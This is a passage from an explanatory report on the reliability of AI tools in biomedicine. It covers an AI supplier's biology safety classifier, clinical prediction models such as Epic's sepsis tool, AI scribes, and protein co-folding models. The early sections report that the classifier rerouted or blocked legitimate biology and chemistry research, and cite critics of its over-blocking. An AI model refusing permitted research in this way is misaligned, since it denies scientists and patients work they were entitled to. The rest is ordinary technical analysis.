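If one request in a million is dangerous, rerouting is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about a million times *c*. If a needless fallback costs a user one dollar's worth of time, a dangerous answer would have to do more than about $1 million of expected harm, which is plausible when the harm is an epidemic. If the fallback costs a laboratory $1,000, because a weaker answer leads to a useless experiment, the threshold is $1 billion. Most people who ask a dangerous question will never manage an attack, and *L* has to be discounted for that. Anthropic and its critics disagree largely about the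 sizes of *L* and *c*, and nobody has good figures for either.

The critics think that *c* is large. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum reported a swift backlash when AI researchers found that it rerouted questions about biological and chemical research. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, admired the model's results in biology but complained of "super-sensitive safeguards" and gave an example of a blocked question. These critics would accept some safeguards, but they object that an imprecise filter also hinders legitimate users, and in medicine this may delay a treatment.

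Figures from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* suggest how much researchers might be missing. The company had Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5's successor, design proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. This is the supplier's own account of its product, and a protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a drug.

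Critics can also point out that Anthropic uses capabilities in its own research that it withholds from others. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results obtained partly with Mythos models at a time when the company's most capable model blocked life-science research. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* says that the company has built a laboratory and intends to run drug programmes, though a spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. The article also notes that some people were sceptical when Anthropic said it had found cases in which its systems could have helped to develop biological weapons.

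None of this shows that Anthropic restricts the use of its models in biology to hold back competitors. Its drug programme targets diseases that other companies find financially unattractive, and OpenAI also concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. But outsiders have to take much of the case for the restrictions on trust, because the supplier that sets them also assessed the risks.

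### What changed in August, and for whom

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had worked with outside experts to rewrite the rules, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results should now rarely be rerouted, and Anthropic expected health professionals to get more help with clinical tasks.

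Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests but did not give a rate, so readers cannot tell how much safety, if any, it gave up to achieve the 85% reduction. The figure also does not apply to everyone. In September Anthropic described it more narrowly, as a fall in interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so a chemist designing a drug may have seen no improvement.

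Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This was a serious gap because drug teams must assess a compound's toxicity before giving it to anyone, although the specialised toxicity models that most drug companies already run did not depend on Fable. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, biologists and chemists were still limited to its Opus models.

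Anthropic offers these researchers the Life Sciences Verification Program. It checks who applicants are and lets those it admits use Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other restrictions stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Fable 5.1. In early September, IntuitionLabs described the program as invitation-only, and Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. Life scientists can apply, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a later version.

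Laboratories admitted to the programme avoid most of the rerouting problem. Their access is no more secure, however, because they now need the continued approval of a supplier that works closely with a government, and the June directive affected Mythos as well as Fable. Laboratories outside the United States have waited longest. OpenAI's programme also accepts only certain institutions that have service agreements with the company, and a small university group with good scientists may not have one.

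Terms of use can also exclude a customer. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. A hospital that forbids suppliers from keeping patients' data could not have used the model under those terms. Anthropic later announced a system that will store the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any data retention.

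### Replacing a lost model

A withdrawal matters less when something else can do the work. A team that used Fable 5 to summarise papers could have moved to Opus 4.8 or another company's model within the hour, because general-purpose language models can do many of the same tasks and a person reads the summaries anyway. Switching to another company's model doesn't help, though, if the same government order covers it.

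Specialist tools are harder to replace. A drug-discovery company may have trained its model on private laboratory data that no competitor holds. If the company went bankrupt, its customers would probably still have the molecules it had already designed for them, but they might find nobody who could score the next batch on the same scale. A team that runs the model on its own computers would lose updates and support, but the software would still work.

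Published test scores are an uncertain guide to whether one model can replace another. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of computer-based research tasks, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so there is no clear difference between them, and on this evidence Opus 5 was a fair substitute. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%. A team that built its work on Fable 5.1 and had to fall back to Opus 5 could expect little more than half as many successes. These comparisons are also imperfect because Anthropic tested the Fable models with their safeguards on, so the Fable scores include biology tasks that were rerouted to Opus 5.

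The newest model is not always the best replacement. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because their suppliers have added safeguards that block risky tasks. A model's usefulness to a laboratory depends on what it will do under that laboratory's own account and permissions. On a protein-design test, Anthropic lists 82.6% for Opus 5.5, close to the 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, but the Opus 5.5 figure is for the model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

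Suppose the drug company finds a replacement that also catches 97% of serious reports. Switching could still be risky, because the two models may miss different reports. Out of 1,000 serious reports, each model misses 30. If their errors are unrelated, only about one report (3% of 30) is missed by both, and the other 29 that the new model misses are ones the old model caught. The staff may have learned that the old model misses reports full of abbreviations, and now read all of those by hand. That check does little good if the new model handles abbreviations well but misses reports translated from Japanese.

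The company therefore has to validate the procedure again, even when the new model is better on average. In regulated work it must be able to show an inspector that the procedure it uses is reliable, and its old test results are for a different model. Staff may also need new instructions and cut-offs. A risk score of 0.7 from one model might mean that seven in ten patients with that score will deteriorate, while the same score from another might mean only that the patient is sicker than most. Regulators have to deal with such changes too. For example, the FDA has changed the model behind Elsa, its internal AI assistant.

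A retest needs about 750 serious reports for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 94% at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 reports for each, the company would expect the old model to miss six and the new one to miss 12, and chance alone could produce much of that difference. Experts must also have sorted the test reports already, or the company has to pay them to do it while the backlog grows.

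Before a planned retirement, the company can run both models on the same reports and review every case where they disagree, but after a sudden withdrawal it can compare the new model only with whatever output it saved from the old one. Better contracts and software that can call several models would shorten the interruption, but the company would still have to test the replacement before relying on it.

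## When a clinical tool gives wrong answers without warning

When a tool fails silently, nothing prompts staff to work around it, so the harm can continue for months or years. The best-documented case is Epic's sepsis model, which ran as installed but missed most of the patients with sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model in numbers

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to the counts in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results look like this:

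| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity was 22/66, or 33%, and the positive predictive value was 22/180, or 12%. Staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

Doctors gave antibiotics in time to 1,030 of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, because they had recognised the infection themselves. The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, which is fewer than five per 1,000 stays, or about one alert in 38. Alerts could help these patients most, but staff had to find them among all the others flagged. Nobody can calculate from these counts how many patients the model harmed or helped, because that depends on what their doctors would have done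 without it.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC, the usual summary measure, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute, traces the gap to two choices Epic made in developing the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

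The timing matters because the model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score jumps at 2:15. Counting this as a correct prediction would credit the model with the doctor's diagnosis. The Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician had acted, so it measured only warnings that could have given the clinician new information.

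Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. That is fair, but a hospital that bought the model for early warning needed to know how it performed under Michigan's definitions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including those for deterioration and readmission, and also found that performance was highly variable and lower than Epic had reported.

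### The revised model

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to the second version, which Epic released in 2022. It is a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert level so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

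| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning before patients met the sepsis criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Even the best site had about three false alerts for every correct one. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was rarest there. The alert cut-offs also differ too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. A Michigan hospital that adopted Emory's cut-off of 37 would probably miss many of the patients who scored between 14 and 37.

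The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, since those scores were unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no usable score. If these patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, meaning the software calculated scores but showed them to nobody. At one cut-off it caught 82% of cases, and about one alert in nine was correct. The results depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, the researchers found 5,832 cases by the definition common in research but only 2,366 by the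 one the US government uses to judge hospital quality. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions, so a supplier could honestly quote different results for the same model depending on the definition it chose.

The two studies differ on whether the new version warns doctors of something they don't already suspect. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC for the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They found no such drop when they excluded scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. Wong and colleagues compared the model with the earliest of all three orders and found that the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

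In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Poor fit to a new hospital

Local tuning helps because a model can learn facts about the hospital that supplied its data instead of facts about disease. An example is the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes in detail. Researchers trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

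The researchers then tried a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was almost enough to do well. A model trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the film to show left and right, but scanners and file formats also left traces across the whole picture, so cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem.

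An experiment confirmed the explanation. When the researchers made pneumonia equally common in the images from both training hospitals, the model performed more consistently across hospitals. When they made it ten times as common in the images from one of them, the model did better on images from the training hospitals and worse on images from elsewhere. A hospital that tested such a model only on its own X-rays could have seen good results and had no reason to doubt them.

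### Drift and changed data feeds

A model that fits a hospital well when it is installed can later become less accurate, a problem called drift. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurement methods all change.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, sort the causes by what has changed. Sometimes the patients' data change. COVID-19 altered emergency patients' breathing and how they arrived, and a model that used both to predict hospital admission became less accurate. In other cases the condition becomes more or less common, which changes the positive predictive value, as moving the alert to another ward would.

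The relationship between data and outcome can also change while both look the same as before. Feng and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts low blood pressure partly from the medicines a patient has taken. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the same list of medicines may imply a different risk, but the tool keeps applying the old relationship.

A changed data feed can cause the same damage overnight. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues had the software assume that a patient was breathing room air whenever the record contained no entry for oxygen. This is sensible for most patients, but if the feed that carries oxygen settings broke, the model would treat a patient on high-flow oxygen as needing none and would probably underestimate her risk. Dutta and colleagues report no such fault, and their weekly checks over five and a half months found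 no drift.

### Invented and omitted text

AI scribes fail differently because a wrong note can still read well. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) describes three stages at which errors can enter. Software transcribes the recording, other software labels who said what, and a language model condenses the result into a note. If a patient mentions that her mother has diabetes, the note may list diabetes as the patient's own diagnosis because of an error in the second stage or because the third left out the mother.

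If the doctor signs that note, the false diagnosis enters the permanent record. The next doctor may choose medicines based on it, and the patient may be invited to screening she doesn't need. Other software may also use the diagnosis. The revised Epic model takes diagnoses as an input, so the scribe's error could alter a sepsis score months later.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented details. A doctor who reads "diabetes" may remember that the patient doesn't have it, but nothing in the note reminds her that the patient also mentioned chest pain when climbing stairs. Ekstrom reports that the few existing error analyses found frequent omissions and that accuracy fell as visits became more complex. The tools may therefore be least reliable for patients with several illnesses, whose notes matter most to the next doctor.

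A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual note-writing in outpatient visits. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both products improved some measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

It is much less clear how often such errors reach the record. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real use. Most measured time and satisfaction, and none compared AI notes with human ones in a structured way. Human notes also contain mistakes, so without that comparison we can't tell whether scribes have made records better or worse. Scribes are used widely enough to justify finding out. If one note in 1,000 kept a serious error after the doctor's review, a company handling 100 million conversations a year would add 100,000 such errors to patients'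 records.

Speech-recognition software is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, but Ekstrom points out that this doesn't establish how much worse the finished notes are, because speech recognition is only one component of the tool. There is almost no evidence on visits with an interpreter.

### Outdated evidence

Doctors also use AI tools to look up what research recommends. Most of these tools search a database of medical articles, then have a language model write an answer from the results, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The search can fail even if the model summarises every article faithfully.

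*Behind the Magic*, a Sensible Medicine essay by University of Chicago student Alex Knapp, uses the treatment of stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) to explain the problem. Doctors long assumed that they should open a blocked artery. A large trial, COURAGE, challenged this, and a later one, ISCHEMIA, strengthened the challenge. But just after COURAGE, most articles on the subject still favoured opening the artery.

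A standard search converts the question and each article into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the articles by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. An article on the same topic as the question scores highly even if later research has refuted it. Suppose 40 articles support the old treatment and four oppose it, all equally close to the question, and the tool retrieves ten. On average, about nine of the ten will support the old treatment. In roughly one search in three, all ten will, and the language model will receive no evidence of disagreement.

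Even when the search returns both sides, the answer may blend them. Knapp cites Javadi and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. Reversals are common enough for this to matter. By one count, about 13% of the articles that made claims about medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* overturned an established practice.

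Suppliers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to recent articles and stronger study designs. A reader of the essay asked OpenEvidence, a tool that many doctors use, how it works, and its answer described these precautions. This is weak evidence that the tool takes them, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its design as easily as a plausible reference. A doctor can test a tool better by asking about a treatment on which she knows medical advice has been reversed, and checking the dates of the articles it cites.

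### What injury reports can reveal

Even when a patient is hurt, it can be hard to tell whether an AI tool was at fault. In the United States, the FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that contain AI. These reports can help investigators spot possible faults, but a report doesn't prove that the device caused the injury, let alone that its AI component did. If a hospital treats a patient's stroke too late, the software may have put her scan too low on the list, the scanner may have been busy, or the radiologist may have overlooked the clot.

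Totals are just as hard to interpret. If the number of problem reports triples after a company adds AI to a device, the AI may be the cause, but the company may also have sold three times as many devices. Telling the difference would require the number of procedures, which the reports don't include.

People are also least likely to report silent failures. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, note that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, yet most patients don't know that an AI tool was involved in their care. Staff may not know either, or may attribute the error to a colleague. Many tools that write notes fall outside the FDA's authority. A small number of injury reports therefore doesn't show that a tool is safe, and a hospital that wants to know whether its tool still works has to measure the tool's performance.

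### Why a tool in use is hard to score

Checking a prediction requires knowing what happened to the patient. For sepsis, this takes hours or days. A tool that predicts a second cancer or death within a year can be wrong for a long time before anyone has the data to show it.

A harder problem is that doctors act on useful alerts, which changes the outcomes used to measure the tool's accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a cardiac arrest unless someone intervenes. A tool flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value is 30%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 60 arrests. The hospital then records 30 arrests among flagged patients and 40 among the rest. Calculated from these records, sensitivity is 30/70, or 43%, and positive predictive value is 30/200, or 15%. If treatment had prevented all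 60 arrests, the measured sensitivity would be zero, and the hospital might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied this effect in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model itself had not changed. They propose adding the prevented cases back in:

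true sensitivity = 1 − (cases without an alert) ÷ (recorded cases + prevented cases).

In the example this gives 1 − 40/(70 + 30), or 60%, which is correct. But the hospital has to estimate the 30 arrests that treatment prevented, using data from patients who did and did not get the treatment. If sicker patients were more likely to get it for reasons missing from the record, the estimate will be wrong. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

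For sepsis, the bias can instead make a tool look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually identify sepsis from records partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient with a borderline illness, who then counts as a sepsis case that the tool caught. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

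Hospitals could avoid both biases by hiding the alerts for a random sample of patients and scoring the tool only on those patients. But once staff rely on a tool, hiding its alerts may deprive those patients of care that everyone else receives. Wong and colleagues say they would ideally have run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. Dutta and colleagues could run the new version silently because they tested it before anyone used it.

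### A running count of missed cases

Feng and colleagues recommend methods that factories have long used to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment, such as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. A hospital could use this chart to monitor Section 1's hypothetical sepsis alert, whose sensitivity fell from 80% to 50% without any visible change in the flow of alerts.

1. Measure the normal miss rate in a local test, here 20%, and choose a miss rate that would be unacceptable, here 50%.
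2. Each time doctors confirm a case of sepsis, look up whether the tool flagged the patient beforehand.
3. Add two points for a miss and subtract one for a catch, but never let the total fall below zero.
4. When the total reaches eight, investigate the data feeds, the patients and any recent changes in practice.

The points come from comparing the two miss rates. If the tool has deteriorated, a miss is 2.5 times as likely (0.5/0.2) and a catch is 0.625 times as likely (0.5/0.8). The logarithms of these ratios are 0.92 and −0.47, or about 2 to −1, so a miss adds two points and a catch subtracts one. A sequence of miss, miss, catch, miss, catch, miss, miss gives totals of 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 and 8, so the alarm sounds at the seventh case.

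While the tool works normally, the total reaches eight by chance about once in 250 cases. With 20 cases of sepsis a month, that is about one false alarm a year. If sensitivity falls to 50%, the chart takes an average of about 14 cases, or three weeks, to raise an alarm. If sensitivity falls only to 70%, the average delay is about 55 cases, or nearly three months. A lower alarm level would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

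Some failures would barely show on the chart. It includes only cases that doctors confirm, so it omits patients whom both the tool and the doctors miss. If the tool misses ten of 20 patients and doctors later recognise only six of those ten, the chart shows six misses in 16 cases, or 38%, instead of the true 50%. The chart also ignores false alerts, which would have to be counted separately. If the tool missed every case on a ward with a tenth of all cases, the overall miss rate would rise only from 20% to 28%, and the chart would typically take more than three months to signal a problem.

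The chart would also have failed to flag the original Epic model's poor performance if a hospital had set its normal level from the first few months of use. The model missed two-thirds of cases in the Michigan test, and a chart that treats that rate as normal gives no alert while the rate stays the same. A hospital has to know that a tool is good enough before monitoring it for changes.

A second chart, of the tool's input data, would fill one of these gaps. If oxygen entries suddenly disappeared from the record, a count of missing values could reveal it within hours, long before enough patients had developed sepsis to affect the first chart. But the second chart would look normal if a new treatment guideline had changed what the same data implied.

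## When predictions mislead drug development

A drug company may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, while a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient flagged for sepsis had it. The drug company's result is also hard to interpret, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, whoever designs them.

### Failed drugs and failed tools

One failed drug is weak evidence against the AI tool behind it. Suppose a good tool doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market from 10% to 20%, and an investor thinks a company's tool is equally likely to be good or useless. If the first drug fails, the investor should still give the tool a 47% chance of being good, because drugs would fail 80% of the time with a good tool and 90% with a useless one. If the first drug succeeded instead, that chance would rise from 50% to 67%. Reliably detecting the difference between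 a 10% and a 20% success rate would take about 200 drugs designed with the tool and 200 designed without it.

Researchers can learn more from tests inside a single programme, because a discovery tool makes several predictions that they can check separately. If the molecule doesn't bind to its target in a test tube, the chemistry model was wrong. If it binds but can't reach the diseased tissue at a tolerable dose, the models of absorption and toxicity were wrong, or people ignored them. If it reaches the tissue and blocks the target but patients don't improve, the choice of target was wrong. To tell these cases apart, a company has to write down the predictions before the tests and measure in patients whether the drug affected its target. If it records only that patients didn't improve, any of the three explanations could be true.

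### A screen of one million compounds

Misleading predictions do much of their damage long before a clinical trial. Suppose a company uses a model to screen 1,000,000 compounds, of which 1,000 are active against the target. On a familiar target, the model finds half of the active compounds and wrongly flags 1% of the inactive ones. If the company tests 500 of the flagged compounds, chosen at random, about 24 will be active on average. On an unfamiliar target, the model still finds half of the active compounds but wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones, so only about 5 of the 500 tested will be active.

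| | Familiar target | Unfamiliar target |
|---|---|---|
| Active compounds flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Inactive compounds flagged | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of flagged compounds that are active | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Active compounds expected among 500 tested | 24 | 5 |

Nobody at the company knows that 1,000 active compounds exist. The chemists see only five weak starting points, compared with 24 in their last project, and may conclude that the target is hard to drug. If the model also finds only a tenth of the active compounds, they can expect to find one active compound in 500 tests, and more than a third of such projects would find none. The company might then abandon a good target.

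To find out whether the model or the target is the problem, the company could have the model score any compounds already known to be active. It could also test a few hundred compounds picked by a different method. If 20 of those are active, the target is not the problem.

The accuracy of Boltz-2, a free model that predicts how a compound sits in a protein and how tightly it binds, varies widely between targets. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that it picked out active compounds very well for the enzyme JAK2 but did worse than a basic older method for another target, AmpC. It did better on targets whose active compounds resembled ones in a database that supplied much of its training data. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a test on molecular glues, small molecules that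 make proteins stick together. For four of six proteins, Boltz-2's predictions had no correlation, or a negative one, with measured binding strength.

Docking, the older method, fits each compound into a fixed protein structure and estimates the match with approximate physics. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared docking with AI models on three real screens. In each screen, chemists had docked between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules by computer, then tested several hundred or more in the laboratory. The last three columns of the table give each method's AUC for telling active compounds from inactive ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

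| Target | Compounds tested | Active | Docking | Boltz-2 binding strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 247 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

AlphaFold 3 did little better than guessing on two targets and slightly worse than guessing on the third. Its confidence score rates the reliability of a predicted structure and was not designed to separate active from inactive compounds, though researchers had hoped it might help. Docking was about 10,000 times faster. The comparison favours docking because most of the compounds had been selected by docking, but Kim and colleagues point out that the chemists had also deliberately included some with poor docking scores.

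### Physics or memory

AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 are co-folding models, which predict the shape of a protein and a compound together from the protein's sequence and the compound's chemical formula. A model could do this by learning how atoms attract and repel each other, or by recalling similar pairs from its training data. Recall works well on familiar proteins but would fail on a truly new target, where a drug company has the least other information.

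Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by sabotaging the place where a compound binds. They began with CDK2, a protein that holds the cell's fuel molecule, ATP, in a pocket. On the computer they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, in three ways:

1. They used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that grip ATP.
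2. They used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
3. They used amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity.

The four models tested mostly kept placing ATP in or near the ruined pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. A physics-based simulation gave ATP a 61% chance of staying in the normal pocket, 42% in the glycine version and 0% in the other two. The models were plainly wrong about those last two versions, but the glycine result is weaker evidence against them than it looks, since ATP might still bind there some of the time.

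Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes on 285 protein–compound pairs with AlphaFold 3 alone. In more than half of the pairs it had first predicted correctly, the model still placed the compound in the same position after the pocket was gone. They suggest this happens because co-folding models look up related proteins before making a prediction, and a protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the model receives almost the same input.

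The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers altered glucose step by step until it could no longer bind to its enzyme, one model moved it out of the pocket at once and two others moved it gradually. Drug teams are unlikely to work with a protein whose whole pocket has been replaced, but tumours and viruses do escape drugs by changing an amino acid or two, so a team needs to know whether its compound will still bind.

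The evidence on such smaller changes is mixed. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* cites a study in which Boltz-2 was insensitive to mutations in the binding site. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* found that the model predicted the effects of resistance mutations fairly well in kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs target. Its predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.81, compared with 0.53 for a simple rule that gave each drug its average strength. This test was on well-studied proteins, since drug companies have worked on kinases for decades.

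### New compounds and new pockets

The largest test of recall of training data is the Runs N' Poses benchmark. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 structures that laboratories had published after September 2021, the training cutoff for four leading models. They matched each structure to the most similar training example, which counted as similar only if the compound, the protein pocket and the way the compound sat in the pocket were all similar. A prediction was correct if it got most of the compound's contacts with the protein right and placed the compound's atoms on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

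Accuracy fell steadily as similarity to the training data fell. Trade journal IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports a success rate of about 20% for the most novel cases. Docking that started from the protein's true shape did about equally well on novel and familiar cases, so the novel ones were not physically harder. Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the compound's position from the most similar training example. On familiar cases, this crude method was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, although the researchers used the true answer to choose which example to copy.

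More data did not solve the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than its predecessor, so more of the test cases resembled its training data, but it performed no better on the cases that did not. This weakness was hard to see in older benchmarks. In one that developers commonly cite, 87% of the structures closely resembled training examples.

Two studies seem to disagree about how accurately AI models predict the way compounds bind to proteins. Kim and colleagues tested models on unpublished structures of 489 compounds bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and another model placed about 70% of the compounds correctly, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for docking. The models did as well on compounds unlike any in their training data as on the rest. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and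 colleagues (2026) tested an earlier Boltz model on 253 structures of GPCRs, a large family of receptors that many drugs act on. The model's top-ranked prediction was right in only 37% of cases, and similarity to the training data did not predict which ones.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Kim and colleagues checked only how similar the compounds were to those in the training data, while Zhang and colleagues compared compounds and protein sequences separately. Škrinjar and colleagues had shown that such measures miss cases where a compound binds in a way that resembles examples in the training data. Mac1 itself was in the training data, with up to 326 of the same laboratory's compounds. The 70% therefore applies to new compounds in a pocket well represented in the training data, which is still a common and valuable task. AlphaFold 3 mostly failed to predict how the protein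 changed shape to fit a compound. It predicted four of 19 cases in which part of the protein chain twisted, and none of 20 in which a loop opened.

*Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* reports a reply from optimists, mainly people who work on these models, that most drug discovery involves familiar targets. They may be right if we count projects, but that offers little reassurance to a company that wants the first drug against a new target.

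Newer models may do better. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, says its private system IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the most novel Runs N' Poses cases. Doubling AlphaFold 3's accuracy would still leave about half of the hardest cases wrong. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance" in Scientific American's *An AlphaFold 4*, but added that outsiders know nothing of the details. Other laboratories can't run the system, so they can't repeat the pocket experiment on it.

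Co-folding models may also rely on both physics and memory. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate for a protein, including those it rarely produces. The shapes changed in physically sensible ways, but the model favoured those close to its training data. This finding comes from one researcher's preprint, but it would explain why the same models pass some tests of physics and fail others.

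### Confidence scores

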